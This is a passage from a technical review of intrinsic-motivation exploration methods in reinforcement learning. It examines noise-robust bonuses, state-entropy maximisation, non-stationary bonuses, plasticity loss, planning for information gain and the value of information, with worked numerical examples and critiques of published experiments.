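$$L = \frac{(s'-\hat s')^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\hat\sigma^2.$$

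Predicting a high variance makes the first term smaller but the second one larger. If $\lambda$ is 1, the best choice of $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared error. The bonus, averaged over all features, is

$$b = (s'-\hat s')^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2.$$

With $\eta = 1$, a source of noise that the network has modelled correctly earns zero on average.

The researchers first tested the idea on pairs of images of handwritten digits, with no agent involved. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network's error stayed high for the random pairs. With the variance subtracted, both kinds of pair eventually received the same bonus.

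In MiniGrid mazes with four and six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. This greatly reduced the number of states an ordinary prediction-error agent visited, but hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent. In the two video games, the aleatoric mapping agent did better than RND, inverse-model features and raw-pixel prediction error with the photographs, but worse than RND and inverse-model features without them.

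The settings make it harder to tell why the method worked. In the video games, $\eta$ was 2, so the bonus fell by twice the predicted variance. At a well-modelled source of noise with a variance of 100, the average bonus would be $100 - 200 = -100$. This agent has a reason to avoid noise, and might also avoid a noisy corridor that leads to unexplored rooms. An agent that measured epistemic uncertainty correctly would be indifferent to noise. In MiniGrid, $\lambda$ was 0.1, which makes the best predicted variance ten times the actual squared error, and the researchers set negative bonuses to zero. The experiments are good evidence that a penalty on noise keeps agents away from a television, but weaker evidence that the network separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

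Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation is not guaranteed, and warn that the predicted variance may be unreliable for data unlike anything in training. This is a serious weakness in an exploration method, because an agent constantly enters unfamiliar territory. If the network wrongly predicts a high variance for a new room, the agent loses the bonus that would have brought it back there to learn.

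When the same researchers applied their method to Bank Heist, the car visited more of the maze and earned a lower score, which supports their interpretation of the original behaviour as a trap.

### Learning progress

To stop noise from attracting the agent, Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that the agent be rewarded for improvement in its model, since a model can't improve at predicting noise. In the simplest version, the agent measures the model's error on a transition, trains the model on that transition, measures the error again, and receives the drop in error as a bonus.

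But measuring the errors before and after a training step on the same outcome can reward the agent for progress it hasn't made. Suppose a pixel is randomly black (0) or white (1), and each training step moves the agent's prediction 0.1 towards the colour it has just seen. The prediction starts at 0.5. If the pixel turns out white, the prediction moves to 0.6 and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the pixel is then black, the prediction moves back to 0.5 and the error falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The agent has received a reward of 0.1 for each step, although its prediction is back where it started.

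This may explain why one-step learning progress did badly in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. In the learnable half, its world model's final error was about 25% higher than that of a randomly moving agent, and it was higher in four of the five seeds. The researchers attribute this to noise in the measure, because a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell. They also point out that random movement is unusually effective in a grid without obstacles and would do far worse in a maze. So the result doesn't mean that learning progress generally does worse than random exploration.

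Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid measuring both errors on the same outcome. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), updates the world model at intervals and trains a second network, the error model, to predict how wrong the previous version of the world model was on average in a given situation. The bonus is

$$b = g(s,a) - \ln\big(\text{squared error of the current model}\big),$$

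where $g$ is the error model's estimate of the previous model's log error. The agent calculates this on a new outcome, before the world model trains on it. At a television, the current model does as badly as the previous one, so the bonus is zero on average.

The logarithm makes the bonus depend on relative improvement, which suits information gain. In the earlier Gaussian example, learning everything about the noisy place would lower the expected log error by only 0.01, compared with 2.40 for the quiet one. Both figures are exactly twice the expected information gain of a single visit.

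Hou and colleagues claim more generally that LPM's bonus is a monotone indicator of information gain. Their theorem shows, under its assumptions, that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that the two are zero in exactly the same cases. This doesn't make the bonus monotone in the gain. If the multiple is 1, the theorem allows a transition with a gain of 0.1 to get a bonus of 0.5 and one with a gain of 0.2 to get a bonus of only 0.3. The theorem also averages the previous error over the agent's belief about its model, while the algorithm averages the recorded errors of a single model.

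LPM did better in most of the tests in the paper that proposed it. On the noisy digits, its bonus was the same for random and predictable pairs from the start and reached zero after about 150 steps. The aleatoric mapping method's bonus took about 400 steps to reach zero and temporarily differed between the two kinds of pair.

They also used a 3D maze with 2,176 positions in three versions: without noise, with a wall of flickering pixels, and with an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM had the highest average coverage across the three, at 1,348 positions. Without noise, EDT, which rewards states that are far in time from earlier states in the episode, covered slightly more positions than LPM. LPM covered more positions with the flickering wall (1,434) than without noise (about 1,269), so differences of this size may not be entirely due to how well a method resists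 noise.

In a version of MountainCar, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that each method visited, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
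| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |

LPM lost the least coverage, but it started well behind ensemble disagreement. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between seeds (a standard deviation of 14.6 points for LPM). An agent indifferent to noise would also lose some coverage, because the car stands still whenever the agent tries the extra action.

Aleatoric mapping did much worse here than in its inventors' experiments. The environments and settings differ, so this doesn't refute the earlier results, but it is a reason not to rely only on tests by a method's inventors. The same caution applies to LPM. None of the tests measured the total information the agents gained.

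### A learned noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang start from a different measure of progress, which is how much each update improves the model on everything the agent has seen so far, not just on the latest transition. Calculating this directly would require testing the model on the whole history at every step.

If later improvements count as much as earlier ones, the intermediate errors cancel out when the improvements are added up. Suppose the model's error on one transition is 5 when the agent visits it, and later updates lower it to 3, 2 and finally 1. The improvements are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, the initial error minus the final one. The agent can therefore receive the whole amount as reward at the time of the visit, if it can estimate the final error. For a random picture, the final error is the *noise floor*, the error that remains after unlimited training.

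A second network, the *critic*, estimates that floor. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the remaining error for the current cell. The bonus is the world model's error before the update minus the critic's estimate, with negative values set to zero. Setting the floor to zero gives ordinary prediction error, and setting it to the error after one update gives one-step learning progress.

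In the grid, only an agent given the true noise floor, which agents normally can't know, did better than the one with the learned critic. The table shows the world model's final error on the 450 learnable cells and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent in them, both averaged over five seeds.

| Bonus | Final error | Late share of time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
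| RND on the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Count of visits | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Separate noise estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Learned critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Attraction to noise explains the first two rows, but not the whole ranking. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the count-based agent's poor result to the time it wasted on random cells. Yet the random agent spent even more of its late steps there and ended with less than half the count-based agent's error. The agent with a separate estimate for each cell spent only a third of its time in the learnable half and still came close to the best result. The world model takes one training step on each observation as it arrives, so the order in which an agent visits the cells may also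 have affected what the model retained.

The grid also makes the noise floor unusually easy to learn. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by exactly 0.5 whether the pixel turns out black or white. Once the model has learned this, its error is $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5 \approx 7.07$ for every picture. The critic only has to learn this one constant for the whole right half, and its estimate was within 5% by step 400. On a real television, some pictures would be much harder to predict than others, and the critic would have to average over them.

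Only some of the critic's mistakes correct themselves. If its estimate for a noisy cell is too low, the bonus stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic the data it needs. But the agent has no reason to return to a learnable cell whose estimate is too high, because the bonus there is zero. In the experiment, 30% of actions were random, which would have brought the agent back to such cells anyway. Random actions are less likely to do this in a large environment. Bhaskara and Wang say they haven't yet tested the method on anything more complex than the grid.

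### Keeping noise out of the representation

Another approach is to stop the noise from reaching the bonus. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, a 2023 paper by Jarrett and colleagues, one network extracts the part of the outcome that the agent couldn't have predicted, such as which channel came on. The world model receives this as an extra input, and the bonus is the remaining prediction error. Training has to keep the extra input independent of the state and action. Otherwise it could contain the whole outcome, and the agent would earn no bonus even where it had a lot to learn. The paper tests the method in a grid world and in Atari games that randomly repeat the agent's actions.

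Mohamed and colleagues give the agent a bonus when the features of its current state and action are far from those of a state it visits later. These features help to recognise which later states belong to the same trajectory as the current state and action. A new random picture at every step doesn't help with this, so the features should not encode it. In a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region, the agent visited every state. But the researchers ran no other method in this test, so it doesn't show whether the features were responsible for this result.

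These features protect only against noise that has no effect on the future. If the features were perfect, the bonus would be highest where the distribution of later states matches the overall distribution in the agent's stored experience. A teleporter that sends the agent to a random familiar place would meet this condition almost exactly, so the agent could earn a high bonus by using it repeatedly, long after learning the odds of each destination.

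A designer who knows where the noise is can also exclude it from the bonus by hand. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) does this in a 10 by 10 grid where an agent catches six randomly moving butterflies. There are about 1.2 billion ways to place six butterflies in separate cells. The bonus counts only the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, which gives at most 3,500 combinations. The agent still sees the butterflies, but their movements don't make a situation count as new.

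The justification for leaving out the butterflies is that they move in a random walk with no unknown parameters, so watching them yields no information gain. This is true for an agent that already knows how they move, but one that doesn't would have something to learn at first, as with the coin. Leaving something out can also hide useful information, for instance if a flickering screen sometimes shows the code for a door.

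Furutanpey and Dustdar note that their environments don't test whether an agent avoids noise. Caught butterflies disappear for good, so the source of noise runs out. RND, which received the full observation including the butterflies, caught nearly as many per episode as the new method (3.26 against 3.47) and reached the exit in a separate maze more reliably. The experiment therefore doesn't show that leaving out the butterflies was necessary.

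Removing noise from the state by hand is also the most direct fix for agents that maximise state entropy. In the screen example, an agent whose state included only its position would spend equal time in each of the ten positions. Its entropy would then have to be measured over positions too. If the analyst still counted the pictures, the agent would appear to have an entropy of 2.99 out of a possible 6.92.

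### Do people avoid the trap?

An experiment by Ten and colleagues inspired Hou and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that people monitor their learning progress when they explore. Someone guided only by learning progress would soon get bored with a noisy TV.

Alireza Modirshanechi and colleagues tested people's response to noise more directly in *Novelty as a Drive of Human Exploration in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2025). Participants searched for rewards in an environment with a highly random region that contained none. They kept exploring that region, and a model based on novelty-seeking explained their choices better than models based on seeking information gain or surprise.

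Both findings can be true. People may notice when they have stopped learning and still be drawn to things they haven't seen before, much like an RND agent that takes images as input. The participants may also have kept returning because they hoped to find a reward there.

This makes people a doubtful standard for judging whether an agent maximises information gain. The adults in Crafter gained more information than every agent, but they may have been looking for novelty or already known what to try. The measure also doesn't include outcomes, so it can't distinguish a player who avoids noise from one who enjoys it.

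## Does the learning algorithm maximise the bonus?

An agent can fail to maximise its objective even if its bonus is exact and its environment has no noise. The learning algorithm still has to find the behaviour that maximises the bonus, and that behaviour keeps changing because the bonus changes as the agent visits states.

### Entropy is not a fixed reward

Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms and earns $-\ln p(s)$ per step, where $p(s)$ is the share of its past steps spent in room $s$. After 60 steps in room A and 40 in room B, the agent earns 0.51 for a step in A and 0.92 for a step in B, so the policy that maximises the bonus goes to B and stays there. After 20 more steps, the agent has spent 60 steps in each room. B soon becomes the more familiar room, and the best policy is then to stay in A. As in the earlier two-room example, the agent's visits over its lifetime have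 an entropy close to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but its visits under each single policy have zero entropy.

This happens because total reward is linear in the agent's visits, while entropy is not. If the agent spends a share $x$ of its time in A, fixed rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ pay

$$x\,r_A + (1-x)\,r_B$$

per step. Unless the rewards are equal, this is highest when the agent never leaves the better room. If they are equal, every split pays the same, including one that ignores B altogether. Entropy is highest at $x = 1/2$, and no fixed reward makes that split the only best one.

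Hazan and colleagues deal with this by keeping every policy their algorithm finds. Each round works as follows:

1. Estimate how the current mixture of policies spreads its visits.
2. Set each state's reward to the rate at which entropy would rise if the mixture visited that state slightly more. This is $-\ln p(s) - 1$, with a small constant inside the logarithm to keep the reward finite for unvisited states.
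3. Find a policy that comes close to maximising this reward. Add it to the mixture with a weight $\eta$, and multiply the older weights by $1-\eta$.

The agent uses the finished mixture by drawing one policy at random according to the weights and following it from then on. In the two-room example, suppose the starting policy stays in A and $\eta$ is 0.1. The first addition lowers A's share from 100% to 90%, and after seven additions the share is 48%. It then moves between about 48% and 53%, which keeps the mixture's entropy within 0.002 of the maximum.

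Averaging the policies action by action into a single policy doesn't work in general. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example in which the agent first goes left or right. From the left it can enter room 1 or room 2, and from the right it can enter room 2 or room 3.

| Policy | Goes left | Room 1, if left | Room 3, if right | Shares of rooms 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
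| Second policy | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of their action probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |
| Average weighted by visits | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The plain average of the two original policies doesn't visit the three rooms evenly, even though each policy does. The policy in the last row works because it weights each original policy's choice by how often that policy reaches the state. A single random policy can always reproduce a mixture's visits in this way, so the mixture isn't strictly necessary. But computing the weights requires estimating how often the mixture takes each action in each state, which is easy with six states but hard with camera images.

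Hazan and colleagues prove that their mixture gets close to the maximum entropy if the planner and the estimate of visits are accurate enough. But the guarantee requires an impractical number of rounds. For 100 states and an error of 0.1 nats, their formula gives about 24 million, each with a complete planning problem to solve. In their tests on MountainCar, a pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot, the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds, and entropy rose throughout.

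Deep reinforcement-learning agents usually keep only their latest network, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. If the policies saved during training have high entropy when combined but each has low entropy on its own, the agent may be alternating like the agent in the two rooms. A better entropy estimator wouldn't stop the alternation.

### One lifetime without memory

A mixture spreads its visits evenly on average, but a single run can still be one-sided. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit every state once. When the agent returns to the middle after exploring one room, a policy that sees only the current position can't tell which room that was, so it chooses at random again.

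If the agent chooses left or right with equal probability on each of its two trips, it visits both rooms half the time and the same room twice the other half. (Mutti and colleagues describe left twice, right twice and one of each as equally likely, but the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.) If only the room counts as the state, an episode's entropy is 0.69 when the agent visits both rooms and zero when it visits only one, so the average is 0.35. An agent that remembers its first trip can choose the other room on its second and get 0.69 every time.

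Pooled over many episodes, both agents have the same entropy, $\ln 2$. The difference depends on whether the average comes before or after the entropy:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[d]\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[H(d)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distribution of visits in one episode. The left side is the entropy of average visits, and memory can't improve its maximum. The right side is the average entropy of a single episode. For this quantity, Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal, while a policy without memory falls short wherever the best it can do is choose at random. They also point out that practical methods compute entropy from a finite batch of experience, which is closer to the right side, although they train policies without memory.

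The loss is largest when the agent makes few trips. With ten rooms and ten random trips, the entropy is 1.77 on average, out of a possible 2.30. With two rooms and 100 trips, it is only about 0.005 below the maximum. Memory therefore matters more for a robot that can make only one expedition than for a simulated agent with a million steps, unless the researcher measures each episode separately.

In the two-room example, a clock would work as well as memory, because the agent could go left at the start and right at the step when it is due back. A clock is less useful if random delays change when the agent returns. In general, finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Even without randomness, an agent with four actions can take about 1.1 trillion different action sequences over 20 steps.

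### A bonus that changes during training

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the rule for rewarding an action in a given state never changes. A count-based bonus such as $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, breaks this assumption because the bonus shrinks with every visit.

Suppose an agent has visited a room 100 times. Another visit gives a bonus of about 0.10, but the average bonus over the first hundred visits is 0.19. If the agent learns from all of these stored bonuses, it will value the room at nearly twice the current bonus. Recalculating stored bonuses before each update removes this error. Even then, the value estimates of the states that lead to the room take many updates to reflect the lower bonus, and the agent may keep going back in the meantime.

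Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare this to an environment that pays differently on odd and even steps. To an agent that can't tell odd steps from even ones, the rewards seem to change for no reason. They become predictable once its input includes that information. The authors' method, SOFE, likewise adds to the agent's input the numbers that determine the bonus:

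- For a count-based bonus, these are the visit counts.
- S-Max, an entropy bonus, fits a Gaussian distribution to the visited states, so the numbers are its mean and variance.
- E3B, a pseudo-count method for images, summarises the features seen during an episode in a matrix, and SOFE adds all or part of that matrix.

The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent sees. If the counts cover only the current episode, they also provide the memory that the agent in the two-room example lacked.

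The drawback is that the agent has to learn about many more situations. A world of 20 states has about a million possible sets of visited states. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to generalise across these situations more easily than they can follow a changing reward.

Their experiments test the learning algorithm more directly than most, because they compare agents that have the same bonus and differ only in whether they see the extra numbers. In three mazes and a large 3D map, agents that saw their visit counts generally covered more ground. S-Max agents also covered more of a maze when they saw the mean and variance. The researchers measured coverage rather than entropy, but since the bonus was the same, the difference must come from how well the agents learned to earn it.

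In a maze where the goal was 75 coordinated actions away, PPO, PPO with memory, and A2C (another algorithm that adjusts the policy directly) came close to the best possible return only with SOFE. The version with memory could in principle have learned to count its own visits, but it still benefited from SOFE. This suggests that memory isn't enough if an agent also has to discover what to remember.

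The comparison is less clear with DeRL, an earlier method that trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. DeepSea is a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and must make the right sequence of choices to reach the reward. The table shows average returns for DeepSea grids of different sizes.

| Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
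| DeRL with A2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SOFE with A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DeRL with PPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| SOFE with PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeRL with DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE does better in the harder versions. This is true with DQN, although the standard deviation at size 30 is 0.33. With A2C, DeRL did better than SOFE at four of the five sizes. The benefit of a stationary bonus therefore seems to depend on which algorithm learns from it.

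### Conditioning on another network

The counts determine a count-based bonus, but other bonuses depend on the weights of a whole network. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2024) rewards the agent where its estimates of future task reward are inconsistent. One network estimates the value of each action. Its Bellman error is the difference between that estimate and the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the next state. A second network learns which actions lead to large errors, and these errors change whenever the first network learns.

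To make the bonus stationary, the second network receives a *fingerprint* of the first. The fingerprint consists of the first network's outputs on a few example states, which compactly describe what that network currently estimates. Training adjusts the example states to make the description useful.

Griesbach and D'Eramo also train the second network on the largest single future error rather than the sum of future errors. With a sum, an agent could prolong an episode to collect many small errors, even if the most informative step would end it.

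Griesbach and D'Eramo's method did better than occasional random actions on all three simple control tasks they tried, averaged over 50 runs. Removing the fingerprint reduced performance in the one task where they tested this, with ten runs per version. This supports their explanation, but the settings found by their automatic search stored only two past versions of the first network. Two versions seem too few for the second network to learn how errors depend on the fingerprint. Griesbach and D'Eramo call this combination of settings nonsensical and suggest that the search may have been too short.

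The method also has its own form of the noisy-TV problem. If a reward is random, the error never goes away, so the agent keeps seeking it. Griesbach and D'Eramo say that the method can't yet handle most stochastic environments, and they removed the random terrain from one of their three tasks.

### Networks that stop adapting

Even if the agent has all the information it needs, its network may lose the ability to learn from new data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Curious agents are particularly at risk because the states that earn the bonus keep changing.

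Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied this in a U-shaped maze with no task reward. Their agent, DEVOTE, has a signal for how unfamiliar a place is and a separate network that estimates how much unfamiliarity the agent can reach from each position. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers partly reset this network and the exploring policy by moving their weights partway towards new random values. They tried five reset strengths, including no reset, and ran each with five seeds for four million steps.

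Stronger resets substantially improved coverage. Without resets, a growing share of the policy's neurons became dormant (average activation at most 5% of their layer's average), and exploration eventually stalled. In maps from single runs, the agents with and without resets had both explored around the start after 250,000 steps. By 500,000 steps, the agent with resets had moved into the other corridor, while the agent without resets was still in the area it had already explored.

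Dormant neurons don't fully explain the result. With a moderate reset strength, almost no neurons were dormant but the agent still explored too little, so a low count doesn't prove that a network can still adapt. The effect of resets depends on the environment. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed one component of DEVOTE at a time, resets mattered most in a spiral maze and less for a simulated running cheetah, where producing and spreading a useful novelty signal was the main difficulty.

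### Detachment and derailment

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed the exploration method Go-Explore, named two related failures. In *detachment*, an agent loses track of a promising area because it has used up the bonus on the way there. In *derailment*, an agent would benefit from returning to such an area, but the randomness in its own behaviour stops it getting there.

Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of a U-shaped maze, explores the first few cells of both arms, then follows the bonus up the left arm to the end. The upper right arm is still unexplored, but the cells leading to it are now familiar and give almost no bonus. If the agent has also forgotten how to go right, there is little nearby bonus to draw it towards the large bonus further on. The stalled agent in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' maze resembles this one, although they attribute its failure to a loss of plasticity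 rather than detachment.

Resetting the bonus each episode makes detachment less likely because the agent can receive it again along the same route. But this also rewards the agent for revisiting familiar states, which an agent that seeks information gain should avoid.

Derailment becomes more likely the farther the agent has to travel. If reaching an area takes 75 exact actions and the agent acts at random on 1% of steps, it completes the sequence without a random action 47% of the time. If it acts at random on 5% of steps, this falls to 2%. The randomness that helps an agent discover new places can also prevent it from returning to them. Go-Explore addresses both failures by storing the places it has reached, returning to one, and only then exploring from there. The goal-choosing agents in Yang and colleagues' comparison also separate travelling from exploring.

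### The same bonus in other environments

Training with the same bonus can succeed in one environment and fail in another. In the tests by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, RND failed in the spiral maze, but in DeepSea and with the cheetah it covered more than SAC, a standard algorithm that explores through random actions. When they combined bonuses with task rewards, RND and DEVOTE were the only methods that solved a maze with a simulated ant. But in a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, RND covered fewer cube positions than SAC did without any bonus.

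Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues examined this question across Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. Griesbach and D'Eramo cite their finding that novelty bonuses have little or even negative effect outside games with sparse rewards, and suggest some possible reasons. The agent may explore regions irrelevant to the task, the changing bonus may be hard to learn from, or adding the bonus to the task reward may change which policy is best.

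Researchers often develop bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge because its rewards are so rare. A heavily weighted bonus does little harm there, since the agent has hardly any task reward to neglect. In a game that gives points every few seconds, the same weight could draw the agent away from scoring, so researchers can't assume that settings tuned only on Montezuma's Revenge will work elsewhere. A low score in another game also doesn't show that the agent failed to maximise its bonus, because it may have collected a large bonus instead of scoring points.

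### Planning for information

An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss information that takes several steps to reach. Suppose a lever beside the agent offers 0.25 nats of information and a room three uninformative steps further away offers 1.20. A one-step agent pulls the lever. An agent that looks further ahead may also pull it if it discounts later rewards heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values the room at 0.87 nats and goes there, but with a factor of 0.5 it values the room at 0.15 and pulls the lever.

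Planning for information gain makes sense because the expected gain from a whole plan is the sum of the expected gains at each step, as long as each is calculated from the belief the agent would have by then. If the agent leaves its belief unchanged while planning, it can count the same information many times. In the earlier lever example, the first pull had an expected gain of 0.248 nats. With the bonus fixed at that value, ten pulls would seem to offer 2.48 nats, although the agent's total uncertainty about the lever is only 0.50 nats.

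Caron and colleagues name MAX (Shyam and colleagues, 2019) and Plan2Explore as two earlier methods that plan for information with an ensemble. Their own method uses its ensemble to simulate trajectories from the current state, adds the expected information gain at each simulated step to the predicted task reward, and trains the policy on the result. It doesn't update the ensemble during a simulated trajectory, so it can overvalue repeated visits, as in the lever example. Regular updates with real data limit how long such a mistake lasts.

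This planner usually escaped the valley in noisy MountainCar, while PPO with the same bonus never did. Unlike PPO, the planner looked ahead. It also got far more practice from each real step, because it trained on ten simulated trajectories of 100 steps at a time. The result is good evidence that planning reduces the real experience an agent needs, but it doesn't show that PPO would still fail with many more real steps. Caron and colleagues say that simpler methods may be enough when data are easy to collect.

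Their maze experiments separate the effect of planning from that of the bonus. They compared SAC on its own, with the bonus, with planning, and with both. SAC with both generally reached the goal in significantly fewer steps, and its advantage was larger in mazes with turns and obstacles than in an open one. Planning without the bonus helped little, which makes sense because planning is of little use when the model's training data contains no rewards. In two mazes with a simulated ant, only SAC with both reached the goal. The ant also received a reward for walking, so these two tests don't show how well the bonus would work without that reward.

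Caron and colleagues also prove that information gain goes to zero as data accumulate, if the agent's initial belief doesn't rule out the true dynamics and the data can distinguish them from the alternatives. Under further assumptions about smoothness, their bound shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)},$$

where $n$ is the amount of data, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the dynamics. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as much in ten.

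The theorem describes how the belief changes once the agent has the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will collect them. An agent that never enters a room can remain uncertain about it forever. The supporting experiment, in noisy MountainCar, doesn't test whether the agent will seek out the data either, because the data came from an agent that acted at random. Expected information gain fell towards zero while prediction error levelled off, which supports the bonus. The evidence that planning reduces uncertainty faster is indirect and comes from coverage and success in the other tests.

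A planner also needs a model that is uncertain in the right places. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on eight standard prediction datasets by leaving a gap in the training data. They scored how well each method's uncertainty separated familiar inputs from badly predicted inputs in the gap, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary ensemble averaged 0.73. Adding fixed random functions that vary over short distances, which the networks learn to cancel only where they have data, raised the score to 0.84. But the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error fell from 0.30 to 0.18, so uncertainty became a worse guide to how wrong the predictions were.

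The same researchers compared DEVOTE with SOMBRL, which derives its bonus from uncertainty in a learned model of the dynamics. SOMBRL covered more than SAC in all three environments without task reward, but less than DEVOTE in the spiral maze and with the cheetah. DEVOTE had some help from tuning, because the researchers used a preliminary test of exploration to choose how quickly its random functions varied in each environment. They also trained SOMBRL's policy on real experience instead of the original method's simulated trajectories, so the comparison tests its bonus but not its planning.

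## Does a higher objective mean better exploration?

An agent can have an accurate bonus and learn to maximise it, but still explore badly because the objective doesn't lead to the exploration people wanted. This is objective mismatch, and better estimators or longer training can make the problem worse.

### Learning that nothing happens

In Crafter, a player can gather a lot of information without making progress. Suppose one player stands facing sand with an empty inventory and presses eight different buttons, none of which does anything. Another spends eight steps on actions such as collecting wood, placing a table and making a pickaxe, each of which leads to a new state. Both have tried eight state–action pairs once each, so the study's log-count measure gives them the same total.

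| Measure | Eight buttons without effect | Eight steps through new states |
|---|---|---|
| Information, in nats | 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5 | 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5 |
| State entropy | 0 | ln 8 ≈ 2.1 |
| Achievements | None | Several |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is why children's achievement scores don't correlate with their information gain. In the journal version of their 2025 preprint, adults' scores correlate with all three objectives, so only the children's result still needs explaining. The researchers add that children may be worse at predicting which actions will work, so they try more actions and make less progress. Counting how many of each child's actions had no effect would test this second explanation directly.

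A more exact measure of information gain wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. It would be low when a player who already knows that a pickaxe can't be made from nothing tries to make one, but a player who doesn't know this learns something from pressing a button that has no effect. If an agent's model treats every state separately, it has to learn the same thing again for each new inventory. An agent that maximised information gain would then have good reason to try every useless button in every state.

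### What information is worth

Entropy and information gain don't measure whether the information is useful. Aly Lidayan, a lead author of the Crafter study, also worked on a theory of this with Dennis and Russell. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its state combines the agent's situation $s$ with its history $h$, which is everything it has seen so far. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each world it might be in. A learning algorithm is then a policy that chooses an action for each combination of situation and history. The best algorithm earns the most reward on average over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

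Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where every meal gives a reward of 21. There is a bush nearby. With a probability of 10% it gives 150 per meal, and otherwise it gives nothing. Moving between the plants costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the caterpillar stays on the weed forever, its return is

$$\frac{21}{1-0.95} = 420.$$

Alternatively, it can go to the bush, try one meal, and then stay if there is food or return to the weed if there isn't. The expected return is

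$$-5 + 0.95\left[0.1\cdot\frac{150}{0.05} + 0.9\left(-5\cdot 0.95 + 0.95^2\cdot 420\right)\right] \approx 600.$$

The trip is worthwhile even though the bush is probably empty, because the caterpillar can change its plan once it knows.

Many standard algorithms optimise a fixed policy under current beliefs, without accounting for later updates to that policy. Going to the bush and staying there regardless has an expected return of only 280, so such an algorithm chooses the weed and never learns about the bush. An exploration bonus can compensate for the value the algorithm leaves out.

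Lidayan, Dennis and Russell divide the value of a state into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}},$$

where $V^*$ is the expected return of the best algorithm and $h_0$ is the initial history. The value of opportunity is what the agent's situation would be worth if it had learned nothing. The value of information is the difference made by what it has learned. These are the values when the caterpillar is at the weed:

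| What the caterpillar knows | Total value | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| The bush has food | 2,845 | 600 | 2,245 |
| The bush is empty | 420 | 600 | −180 |

Under this definition, bad news has a negative value, even though it saves the caterpillar a wasted trip. The average over both outcomes is about +62, which is how much the caterpillar would gain from being told about the bush for free.

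Information gain doesn't measure how useful a discovery is. Finding out about the bush always yields 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 10% chance. If the good bush gave only 50 per meal, the information gain would be the same, but the trip would be worth 410 and the caterpillar should stay on the weed. It should also stay if the bush gives 150 but the discount factor is 0.8, since the trip is then worth about 100 and staying is worth 105. An agent that maximised information gain would go to the bush in all three cases.

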